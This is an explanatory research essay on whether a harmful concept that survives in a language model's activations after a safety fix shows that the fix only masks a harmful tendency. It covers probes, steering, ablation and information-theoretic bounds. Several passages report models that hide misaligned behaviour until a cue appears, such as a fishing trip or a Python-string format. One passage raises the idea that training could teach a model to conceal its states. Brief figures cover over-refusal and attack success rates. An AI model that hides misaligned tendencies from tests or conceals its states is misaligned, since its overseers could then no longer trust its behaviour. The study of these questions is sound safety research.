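# Whether a Surviving Internal Representation of a Harmful Concept Indicates Masking

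## What does it mean to say a safety fix only masks a harmful tendency?

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text from very large collections of writing, much of it from the web. It picks up insults, lies and instructions for dangerous acts along with grammar and facts. Developers therefore apply safety fixes, which are further training or direct edits meant to stop the model from behaving harmfully. A fix only masks a harmful tendency if the tendency persists and something else in the model stops it from showing in the model's behavior. If the tendency is gone, the fix has repaired the model, even if the model still knows about the harmful material. Ordinary tests can't distinguish the two cases because the model behaves well in both, so some researchers have looked for the difference inside fixed models.

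Researchers who look inside a model after a safety fix often find that its representation of harm has survived. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, to prefer non-toxic continuations of a text over toxic ones. Its toxicity fell, but the parts that promoted toxic words remained almost unchanged. Lee and colleagues concluded that the capability was "not removed, but rather bypassed". Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, still describe the case that way.

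Written out in steps, the inference from survival to masking runs as follows.

1. Before the fix, the model contained a representation of toxicity, and that representation helped to cause toxic output.
2. After the fix, the model no longer produces toxic output in tests.
3. After the fix, the representation is still there.
4. If a representation that served a harmful tendency is still there, the tendency is still there too.
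5. The tests include prompts that used to bring the tendency out, so if it is still there, something must now be blocking it.

Conclusion: the fix masked the tendency and did not remove it.

Experiments can check premises 1, 2 and 3 more or less directly. But premise 4 infers a way of behaving from a part of the model, and nobody can confirm that inference by inspecting the weights. The argument above relies only on the survival of such parts, whereas Lee and colleagues also showed that amplifying a few of them brought the toxic output back.

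### Weights, activations and directions

A model's weights are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model is in use. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights and the text it is processing, so they change from one text to the next.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream at each token's position. Each layer reads this vector and adds the result of its computation back in. In the version of GPT-2 that Lee and colleagues used, the vector has 1,024 numbers and passes through 24 layers. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers pass information to one another, describes earlier layers writing features into small regions of the stream and later layers reading them out. After the last layer, the model turns the vector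 into a probability for every possible next token.

Researchers usually look for a direction in the stream that represents a concept. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains this with an imaginary model of three neurons. If the model's average activations over many texts about cats are [0.8, 0, 0.35], the arrow from zero to that point is a candidate "cat direction", and a text whose activations lie close to it is probably about cats. To find a harmfulness direction, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, subtracted the average activations on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones.

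A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. Lee and colleagues built one from 561,808 online comments, each labeled toxic or non-toxic, and it classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly. A probe's success shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. A pattern counts as a representation here only if it carries information and the model uses it.

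Researchers test whether a model uses a representation by intervening on its activations as it runs, either adding a direction (steering) or removing one (ablation). Zhao and colleagues gave models harmless questions, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and then asked whether the request could cause harm. The models normally answered no. Steering along the harmfulness direction pushed them towards yes. Steering along a separate refusal direction, which tends to make a model decline ordinary requests, left the answer at no.

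### Stored concepts and active concepts

Each layer of a transformer includes a block called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, and its arithmetic makes the difference between storing a concept and using it quite exact. In the GPT-2 case the block holds 4,096 pairs of vectors, a key k and a value v in each pair. If x is the vector that enters the block, the output is

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m₄₀₉₆v₄₀₉₆, where mᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ).

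The function σ passes large positive numbers through almost unchanged and squeezes negative ones to nearly zero. The keys and values are weights, so they are the same for every text, but the coefficients m are activations that depend on x. Suppose one value vector points towards swear words. It is always in the weights, but it affects the output only when x lines up with its key and makes its coefficient large. A fix can therefore leave every such vector unchanged and still change how often they affect the output by shifting x, which is what happened in GPT-2 according to Lee and colleagues.

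So "the concept survived" may mean that the concept is still in the weights or that it is active on some text, and the first claim is much weaker. In larger models, too, later training seems to change when concepts become active more than it changes the concepts themselves. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted directions for 171 emotion words from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared the finished assistant with the base model, which had learned only to predict text. The two models' patterns of emotion activation correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally charged ones. Directions such as "spiteful" and "playful" had become less active, and "brooding" had become more active. The researchers used the same directions for both models, which assumes that later training had not changed what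 the directions mean.

Even when a harmful concept is active, that does not by itself show a harmful tendency. The same emotion directions respond to the user's feelings, a fictional character's feelings and the assistant's own role. For example, "angry" became active while the assistant was refusing to help design a product that would addict children, and it would be a mistake to interpret that activation as a hostile tendency.

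### Detector, producer and tendency

"The model's representation of toxicity" can mean at least three things. One of Lee and colleagues' test prompts, "You are such a piece of", illustrates how they differ.

The **detector** is whatever in the model represents that the text is heading for an insult, and it doesn't produce any text itself. A probe might read it, and a content moderation model would need one to flag the sentence.

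The **producer** is the part of the model that makes toxic words more likely to come next. In GPT-2, it includes a value vector in layer 19 that most strongly promotes several expletives, along with "garbage" and "trash". When Lee and colleagues subtracted that vector from the residual stream, the model's most likely next word changed from an expletive to "work".

The **tendency** is GPT-2's disposition to complete the insult when given this prompt, and the model can have that disposition even if it never receives the prompt. The tendency isn't located in any single part of the network, because it depends on which texts activate the producer, how strongly they activate it, and what else in the model counteracts it. After the fix, GPT-2 continued the prompt with "work", which turned it into a compliment. The expletive was still the third most likely next word, so even on this one prompt the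 tendency had weakened but not vanished.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) made much the same distinction when they found directions for deception inside another Claude model. They warned readers of the difference between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying in the real world".

There is now good experimental evidence that the split between detector and producer is real. Orgad and colleagues scored every weight in several models by how much it contributed to harmful answers. They then set to zero the weights that contributed most, except those that ordinary tasks also needed. This removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights, or some 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion. Harmful output dropped sharply, even under attacks that stop a model from refusing, but the models could still mostly detect harmful requests,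 explain what was wrong with them and refuse them. Removing a similar number of random weights had no such effect. Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions and found that the models' internal judgement of which instructions were harmful barely changed. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) draws a similar distinction between internal features that mainly analyse the input and those that mainly affect the output.

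The separation is a matter of degree, though, and in GPT-2 the two overlap. Lee and colleagues identified the toxic value vectors by how closely their directions matched the probe's, and subtracting the probe's direction from the last layer roughly halved the model's toxicity score. A probe that reads the final layer may partly detect the word the model is about to write. Orgad and colleagues found a clean separation mainly in safety-trained models, and much less of it in their counterparts without safety training. GPT-2 had no safety training before its fix, so the overlap is unsurprising.

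Premise 4 seems to make a different claim under each of the three senses of "representation", and the argument looks strongest when it shifts from one sense to another partway through. If "representation" means the detector, the premise is false as a general rule, because a model can recognise insults without being inclined to write them. If it means the producer, the premise has some force, because it would be odd for a model to keep machinery for toxic words that it has no use for. But that machinery does not amount to a tendency if nothing activates it. If "representation" means the tendency itself, premise 4 is trivially true, and the argument then depends on premise 3, which a comparison of weights before and after the fix cannot establish.

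### Three hypotheses about a fixed model

Suppose a model has had its fix and passes its tests. Three accounts of its state are open.

| Hypothesis | Can a probe still read the concept? | Does the tendency persist? | What to expect in conditions nobody tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept gone | No | No | No harmful output, and poor recognition of harm |
| Repair: concept kept, tendency gone | Yes | No | Good behaviour continues |
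| Masking: concept kept, tendency blocked | Yes | Yes | Harmful output returns wherever the block fails |

If a model still represents a harmful concept after a safety fix, that is evidence against the fix having removed the concept. It doesn't show whether the fix repaired the model or only masked the harmful tendency, because we would expect the concept to survive in either case. A fix may also repair the model's behaviour on one family of prompts and only mask the tendency on another.

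Ordinary training seems to erase a concept from a model's internal representations slowly, if at all. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studies models that learn an artificial set of grammatical rules and are then trained further on text that omits half of them. The omitted rules' share of the output soon falls from one half to nearly zero, but their internal representations fade only after orders of magnitude more training. Until then, the models still use the omitted rules to predict text that contains them. Grammatical rules are very different from toxicity, but if safety training behaves similarly, we should expect a harmful concept to survive almost any fix of normal length, good or bad.

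Orgad and colleagues' edited models are harder to classify as masked or repaired. They kept the harmful concept but lost most of the harmful output because part of the mechanism that produces it was missing, which looks like repair. But further training on harmful examples largely restored the output, although some of the restored answers had the form of harmful instructions without usable content. This could mean that the old tendency came back, or that a model that already had the relevant knowledge learned a new one.

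### What a blocked tendency can do

The difference between repair and masking matters because a masked model may behave well only under conditions like those of the tests. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) give the clearest demonstration in *Conditional misalignment*. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. In one experiment they trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless, and mixing in harmless data is one of the proposed remedies. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to general questions or to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

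They also tested a fix applied after the harmful training, which is the usual order. They took models that had learned to write insecure code and trained them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The models could then pass the standard questions but still misbehave when a prompt asked for the answer in the format of a Python string, a cue from the code they had originally trained on.

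The researchers planted these tendencies on purpose, and the remedies often lowered the rate of bad answers even when the cue was present. One could also describe the result as a narrower tendency rather than a broad one that has been blocked, although the difference would matter little to the user on the fishing trip. More important for the inference above, the evidence is all behavioural, so it shows that a fix can hide a tendency from standard tests but not that a surviving representation would have revealed it.

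Sofroniew and colleagues raise a related concern about how a block might form. They suggest that training a model not to express negative emotions may leave the underlying representations unchanged and teach the model to conceal them, and that this concealment could then spread to other kinds of dishonesty. They did not test this.

The original tests also leave out further training. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) judges a fix by how much bad behaviour it removes immediately, how well the model keeps its general abilities, and whether the behaviour returns when training resumes. Some of that resumed training uses the data that originally caused the behaviour, and the rest uses ordinary reasoning problems, which a developer might add for reasons unrelated to safety.

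## Why would a well-behaved model still represent harm?

A harmful concept may survive a safety fix because the fixed model needs it to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to poison a neighbour but will explain how to poison rats. Its response depends on its activations, so its activations must differ between the two requests. If it responds correctly to thousands of varied requests, something in its activations must vary with whether a request is harmful. A fix that erased every trace of this difference would make the model treat both kinds of request alike.

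This is the necessity argument, the main objection to inferring masking from a surviving representation. If it is sound, any model that refuses selectively should contain information about harm, whether its fix repaired the harmful tendency or only masked it.

### How much information a layer must carry

Information theory makes the argument exact. Let Y stand for whether a request is harmful, H for the activations at one complete layer, and D for the model's decision to refuse or answer. The mutual information I(Y; D) measures, in bits, how much the decision reveals about whether the request was harmful. It is 0 when the decision has nothing to do with harm. If half of the requests are harmful, it is 1 when every decision is correct. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. The later layers receive nothing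 about the prompt except through H, so

I(Y; D) ≤ I(Y; H).

Models often pick their words partly at random, but that makes no difference here because randomness adds no information about the request.

For the bound to hold, H must include the residual stream at every token position, because later layers can draw on any of them. If the model settles on a refusal only after writing several words, H must include the positions of those words too. A single neuron or position may carry much less than the bound.

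Now suppose that half of the requests are harmful and that the model decides correctly on 95% of each kind. Before seeing the decision, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about the request. After seeing a refusal, the observer should be 95% confident that the request was harmful, and after seeing an answer, 95% confident that it was harmless. The uncertainty that remains is

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits.

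The decision therefore contains about 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits of information about harm, and every complete layer between the prompt and the decision must contain at least that much.

The amount of information about harm that a model needs depends on how selectively it refuses. It rises to 0.92 bits for a model that makes the correct choice 99% of the time. An overcautious model that refuses 95% of harmful requests but also half of the harmless ones needs 0.21 bits, and a model that refuses everything needs none. So a high refusal rate on harmful requests does not by itself show that a model can recognise harm.

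### What the bound leaves open

The bound is correct, but almost any transformer meets it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that a standard transformer almost surely gives different activations for different prompts, even at the last token alone. The proof treats the activations as a very smooth function of the weights. Because of this smoothness, the activations for any two prompts match either at every setting of the weights or only at a vanishingly small set of them. The paper rules out the first case by constructing settings that give the two prompts different activations. Random initial weights fall outside the small set with probability one, and ordinary training never moves them into it. In billions of comparisons on six models, the researchers found no two prompts with the same activations.

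GPT-2 meets the conditions of the proof, according to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026). A complete layer of GPT-2 therefore holds everything the prompt reveals about harm, both before and after a safety fix, and even before any training. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) made a similar point about BERT, an earlier language model. They showed that its activations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, and questioned whether probing for such information made sense as a scientific project.

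It makes more sense to ask how easily the rest of the network can use the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an intercepted message in code. In principle the coded text contains the enemy's plans, but a reader without the key can learn nothing from it, and decoding it makes the information usable without adding any. They define usable information relative to a family V of permitted predictors:

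I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y) is the lowest average error (measured as log loss) that any predictor in V can achieve without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can achieve with X. The usable information is the difference between the two. If V contains every possible predictor, this difference is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors, it is roughly what a linear probe can read. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase from one layer to the next.

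The necessity argument therefore doesn't show that a linear probe could read harm at any given layer. A linear readout is closest to guaranteed at the end of the model, where a transformer scores each possible next word with a linear function of its final vector. If a model's refusals all begin with the same word, the score for that word is close to a linear readout of the decision to refuse. But a signal for refusal isn't necessarily a signal for harm, and Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for the two.

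The argument also doesn't show that the model can produce anything harmful. A moderation model that outputs only "harmful" or "harmless" meets the bound but can't write an insult.

The necessity argument also does not apply to a model that treats all inputs alike. Lee and colleagues' GPT-2, the case that started the debate, continues texts and does not refuse requests. A fix that made swear words less likely after every text, toxic or not, would not require the model to recognize toxicity. The necessity argument therefore better explains why harm representations survive in chat models than why they survived in GPT-2.

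### Could keywords be enough?

A selective model might also rely on something much cruder than a concept of harm. If most of the harmful requests in a test contain words such as "bomb" or "kill" and few of the harmless ones do, a model that refused whenever such a word appeared could get 95% of its decisions right. Its layers would meet the 0.71-bit bound even if they represented only whether those words were present.

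On a test like that, the objection succeeds. But researchers can pair each harmful request with a harmless one that contains the same suspicious words, such as a question about how to kill the lights. The words then give no clue, and a keyword rule carries 0 bits about harm. If C stands for the suspicious words in a request, the inequality still holds with C fixed:

I(Y; D | C) ≤ I(Y; H | C).

A model that still decides correctly 95% of the time on such pairs must therefore carry at least 0.71 bits of information about harm beyond what the keywords provide.

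Probe results also need to be compared with a baseline. Pimentel and colleagues compared what a probe could predict from BERT's activations with what it could predict from the identity of each word alone. For parts of speech, BERT's activations gave a higher estimate in only five of eleven languages, so a probe can score well while using little more than vocabulary. *Conditional probing* (2021) proposes a similar comparison between a probe given only the baseline and one given both the baseline and the representation. The difference in usable information is what the representation adds.

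There is some evidence that harm representations in certain models go beyond keywords. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) tested 16 models on matched pairs of harmful and safe sentences. Replacing the negation word with a meaningless marker lowered scores for the models that had consistently separated harmful from safe sentences, but not for the others. In the first group, the internal signal seems to depend on how "not" changes a sentence's meaning, which a list of dangerous words could not capture.

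Most models probably fall somewhere between a keyword list and a full concept of harm. Where a model falls in that range does not much affect the argument about masking. Even a poor representation, one that tracks harm on ordinary requests but fails on unusual wording, will remain after a successful fix if the model relies on it to refuse.

### Do models that recognise toxicity produce less of it?

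In *Aligned Probing*, Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2025) used probes to measure how strongly more than 20 models from the OLMo, Llama and Mistral families encoded the toxicity of their input, and compared this with the toxicity of their output. Models that encoded input toxicity more strongly wrote less toxic text. We might expect the opposite if a surviving representation of toxicity were a sign of a hidden toxic tendency. The researchers report causal as well as correlational evidence, which is important because the models also differ in many other ways that could explain a correlation.

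Training new models from scratch gives more control over those differences. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on differently filtered data. Their strictest toxicity filter removed about 39% of C4, a large collection of web pages. Compared with a model trained on all of C4, the resulting model scored 52.1% lower on toxic generation but only 5.2% lower on identifying toxicity. When they instead removed the least toxic 8% of the pages, the toxic generation score rose by 15.6% and the identification score by 1.4%.

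The drop in identification accuracy varied widely between tests. Accuracy fell from 91.1% to 90.2% on ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements about minority groups. It fell from 84.2% to 75.6% on the hardest test, one of a series of adversarial hate-speech datasets. We would expect this pattern if crude cues are enough for easy examples and only the hard ones need a richer concept.

We can't tell from the experiment exactly what the filtered model knew. The researchers fine-tuned every model on each identification task before testing it, so the scores partly measure how well a model could learn to spot toxicity from that training. The strict filter also left much less text to train on. Even so, the results suggest that a developer can greatly reduce a model's toxic output without losing much of its ability to recognize toxicity, and that removing the concept itself is much harder.

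Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the opposite experiment in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, adding toxic text. Building on Lee and colleagues' finding, they reasoned that if later training bypasses the knowledge of toxicity without removing it, it may be better to strengthen that knowledge from the beginning. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from the anonymous forum 4chan, whose share ranged from 0% to 25%.

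The extra toxic text improved the model's internal representation of toxicity. The researchers fitted a probe to each attention head (a component that moves information between token positions) using 8,960 labelled texts. With 25% toxic data, average probe accuracy was about one percentage point higher than with none, and more heads reached high accuracy. Without any fix, the models trained on toxic data also wrote more toxic text. After a fix, they wrote less toxic text than the models trained without toxic data. The table gives an automatic classifier's toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, on ToxiGen prompts.

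| Fix | Clean data only | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

The steering results are partly built into the method, because a model with a cleaner toxicity direction should respond better to steering along it. Strong steering also made the model trained on toxic data noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The DPO result is more informative because DPO does not use the toxicity direction. It trains a model to make some responses more likely than others, as Lee and colleagues did with GPT-2. DPO lowered toxicity by about 2.5 points in the clean model and by 22 points in the model trained on 4chan data. The advantage of including toxic data was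 largest when it made up around 10% to 15% of the training data, and shrank above that.

These scores come from ordinary test prompts, so we can't use them to distinguish repair from masking. Li and colleagues also ran an automated attack that searches for text that will make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, it succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the other. With strong steering, those rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. They didn't attack the DPO models, so we don't know whether the largest improvement from ordinary training would have persisted under attack. The experiment does show that a stronger representation of toxicity can make a fix work better, which is hard to reconcile with treating that representation as a defect.

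Internal representations of harm also usually seem to survive training that targets them directly. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) used a probe's readings to train billion-parameter models to be less toxic. New probes fitted after training still detected toxicity with high accuracy. The results did not show whether the preference training had eliminated "toxic reasoning" or had made the output non-toxic while leaving toxic representations intact.

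### Concepts a model has orders to avoid

People told not to think about a white bear tend to think about one. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote 136 prompts in which one of 17 concepts, including white bears, weapons, self-harm and fraud, might naturally come up. Each prompt had five versions. For example, a request to describe an arctic environment came with no further instruction, an order to include a white bear, an order not to mention one, a ban that described the animal without naming it, or a ban on something unrelated, such as flowers.

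| Version of the prompt | Probe score for the concept | Responses that mention it | Similarity of responses to the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.16 | 10.0% | 0.275 |
| Include it | 0.76 | 48.3% | 0.395 |
| Direct ban | 0.79 | 0% | 0.284 |
| Indirect ban | 0.66 | 0% | 0.282 |
| Unrelated ban | not reported | 12.3% | 0.299 |

The forbidden concept was about as readable to the probe under a ban as under an order to include it. The probe scores are averages over all token positions at the layer where the direct ban had its largest effect. The indirect ban also raised the score in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B.

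Ramnauth and Scassellati interpret this as "a fundamental gap between behavioral and representational alignment". In their view, a ban suppresses what the model writes but leaves the concept active inside it, where a small change to the prompt might bring it back out. As further evidence, they note that responses under a direct ban were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than responses to the plain prompt. When the ban concerned self-harm, the model often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care instead.

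An alternative to masking is that the model needs the concept to obey. A model that must avoid mentioning white bears but may mention seals has to represent the difference between them, just as a model that refuses selectively has to represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Ramnauth and Scassellati allow for this explanation in their discussion. They also acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, so they can't tell whether the persisting representation helps the model comply or only accompanies compliance.

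The rival reading seems to me too weakly opposed by the data to dismiss, and some of the numbers favour it.

The direct ban names the concept, so a probe that averages over the whole prompt will detect it no matter how the model behaves. The indirect ban only partly avoids this problem, because describing a white bear still conveys the idea of one. When measured only at the last token, which has the most direct influence on the next word, the direct ban's effect peaked in the first few layers and then faded.

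The drop in mentions to 0% is also hard to interpret because the researchers excluded responses that broke a ban. They report 375 responses under the direct ban and 408 for the plain prompt. If all 33 missing responses broke the ban, the true rate was about 8%, not far below the 10% without any instruction. The similarity scores are also ambiguous. Responses under the direct ban were closer to the concept than responses to the plain prompt, but further from it than responses under an unrelated ban. The exclusions may explain part of that second gap, because they removed responses that mentioned the concept under the direct ban but not under the unrelated one. Still, the comparison gives little reason to think that forbidding a concept makes it leak into the text.

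The first and third rows of the table are the most useful comparison for the question of masking. The ban raised the probe score from 0.16 to 0.79, while mentions of the concept fell or stayed roughly level. A score that rises when a model is told to avoid something can't measure how inclined the model is to do it. A ban in a prompt is a clear case of a block, because it leaves the weights unchanged and the model can mention white bears again as soon as the ban is removed. We know this from how prompts work, and the probe score adds no further evidence.

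A representation that a model needs in order to obey an instruction can still cause problems. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) draw on a psychological account in which people check that they are avoiding a forbidden thought by bringing it to mind, which makes it harder to avoid. They told nine language models not to use certain words, added distracting text, and then measured the probability of those words. Semantic distractors produced the strongest rebound in the forbidden words, while repetition helped the models comply. So a harmful concept that stays active because the model is monitoring for it could still make a lapse more likely under some conditions, and only testing the model's behaviour under those conditions would reveal this.

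## What does it show that a harmful concept can be read from a model's activations?

A successful probe shows that a model's activations differ between harmful and harmless text in a way that a simple classifier can detect. It doesn't show that the difference is about harm, because the two sets of text may also differ in vocabulary or phrasing. It also doesn't show that the model uses the difference. Many claims that a harmful concept survived a safety fix rely on probes, so they have both problems.

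### How much of the score belongs to the probe?

A probe is itself a trained model, and a flexible one can learn a task on its own from any activations that preserve the text. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. Their probes labelled words by part of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 and kept that label wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these arbitrary labels, so a probe can only get them right by identifying the word and memorising its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as

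selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech but also 92.8% on the random labels, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe reached 97.2% on parts of speech but only 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26 points. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second but lower selectivity, perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first. Comparing probe accuracy before and after a safety fix could mislead in the same way if the fix changes how easily a probe can identify words.

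Pimentel and colleagues agreed that probes need a baseline but objected to the control task. It always gives a word the same label, even a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb in English. The best solution is therefore purely to memorise the labels, and the task isn't much like language.

Selectivity is still a standard check, and is presented as such in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research. The control can also be designed to test for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which internal states from a model's written reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states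 at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes beat their controls.

### Harm probes and the wording of prompts

The most likely shortcut for a harm probe is the wording of the request. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful from ordinary requests in Gemma, Llama and Qwen chat models. Accuracy was above 98% on new requests from the same datasets but fell sharply on other datasets. One probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.5% on the kind of data it was trained on, but detected only 29.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 41.7% of those in AdvBench, two common test sets. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, did nearly as well as the probes on the original data.

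Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o remove the harm from harmful requests while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A Llama probe had scored 99.5% on AdvBench and ordinary requests, but it classified only 20.6% of these cleaned requests as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to 96.0%. The probe had apparently learned how requests in the harmful datasets are usually phrased. Probes also misclassified 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process.

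Wang and colleagues conclude that harm probes mostly learn surface patterns. I think this is evidence about the probes and their training data more than about the models. If the harmful examples share a phrasing that the harmless ones lack, a probe can separate the two by phrasing alone, even if the activations also contain the examples' meaning.

A probe may need very little to score highly, as a study of the open model Olmo 3 7B shows. The researchers tested 39 saved versions of the model, from its random initial weights to the finished chat model. For each of seven kinds of harm, including violence, financial crime and privacy violation, they computed a direction from average activations, as Zhao and colleagues did, and used it as a probe. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Chance is 0.5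 and a perfect score is 1.

The probes scored about 0.9 or more even near initialisation, when the model had learned almost nothing. Random weights still produce different activations for different words, so a direction can separate prompts by vocabulary alone.

The researchers then had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary with the same meaning. For some kinds of harm, early scores dropped to between roughly 0.6 and 0.8. Scores for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum even in the untrained model, so the rewriting can't have removed every shortcut. Scores also depended on which harmless examples were in the test set. When these were Wang and colleagues' cleaned requests, which shared a structure with the harmful prompts, the untrained model scored near chance and later versions improved fairly steadily. Early scores were high again when the rephrased requests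 were used instead.

So a probe score of 0.9 on a fixed model is weak evidence that a concept of harm survived, because an untrained network might score as well. A score near the ceiling may also stay the same after a fix badly damages the concept, if enough information about vocabulary remains for the probe to use. A claim of survival therefore needs matched prompts, a word-count baseline, and a comparison with the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the model. The GPT-2 case from the start of the debate has better support, because Lee and colleagues compared the weights before and after the fix and intervened on them.

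Trained models may nevertheless have a concept of harm. The finished Olmo model still scored highly on the rewritten prompts, which suggests that it had learned more than vocabulary.

### From information to use

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a general problem for probing, which is that a probe can find information in a model's activations without showing that the model uses it. The paper describes interventions as a partial remedy. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed one in *Amnesic Probing*, which removes a property from a model's activations to test whether the model then gets worse at its task.

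Iterative nullspace projection removes a property by fitting a linear probe for it and deleting the directions the probe relies on. If W is the matrix of the probe's weights and h an activation vector, the method replaces h with Ph, where P is a projection chosen so that WPh = 0. The probe's output then no longer depends on the activations. The method fits a new probe to the projected activations and repeats the process until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common label.

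Removing any direction may do some damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives their results, in percentages, for the last layer of BERT, which predicted words with about 94% accuracy before any removal.

| Property | Guessing the most common label | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
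|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probes could detect where phrases begin and end, but removing that information did not harm BERT's word prediction. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate meaningfully with how much BERT depended on the property.

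Elazar and colleagues point out that BERT may still have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. The result also depends on the task. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing information about phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points, slightly more than removing random directions did. In a model with a safety fix, toxicity could likewise remain readable at a late layer without affecting which word the model predicts next, or it could affect some tasks and not others.

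The Olmo researchers also tested whether the model uses these directions, by steering the finished chat model with directions from different stages of training. The earliest directions had separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, but they either made the output incoherent or failed to control refusal reliably. Directions from about 100,000 training steps onward had modest, predictable effects. This fits the idea that the early directions tracked vocabulary, although they may also have failed because later training rearranged the activation space.

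Information in a model may also affect one decision but have little effect on another. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) identified a small set of directions that separate moral from neutral text in the chat version of OLMo-3-7B. He copied increasing portions of this set between matched requests and measured how far the model's decisions changed. Its moral judgements changed more as he copied more of the set. Its refusals changed about as much when he copied a single harm direction as when he copied the whole set, and about three-quarters of what drove them lay outside the set. The causal test used only 42 pairs of requests, and Llama's refusals seemed to draw on moral content more broadly.

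### What makes a pattern a representation?

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, brings these checks together. She takes three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and turns each into an experiment. A pattern of activations represents a property, such as whether a request is harmful, if

1. the activations carry information about the property,
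2. the system uses that information to perform its task, and
3. the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

She offers these as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

A successful probe is enough for the first condition. The second requires an intervention a that changes the activation vector h so that probes for the property become less certain:

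H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)).

Here g(h) is a probe's predicted probabilities for the possible labels, and H is their entropy, which is highest when all labels are equally probable. Nobody knows exactly how later layers read the information, so the inequality must hold for every successful probe that could plausibly resemble the way they do. The intervention must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged.

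Finally, the output must get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model must continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If an intervention removes information about whether the subject is singular, the two probabilities should move towards 50% each. If the model instead switches to "was", the change doesn't show that it was using that information.

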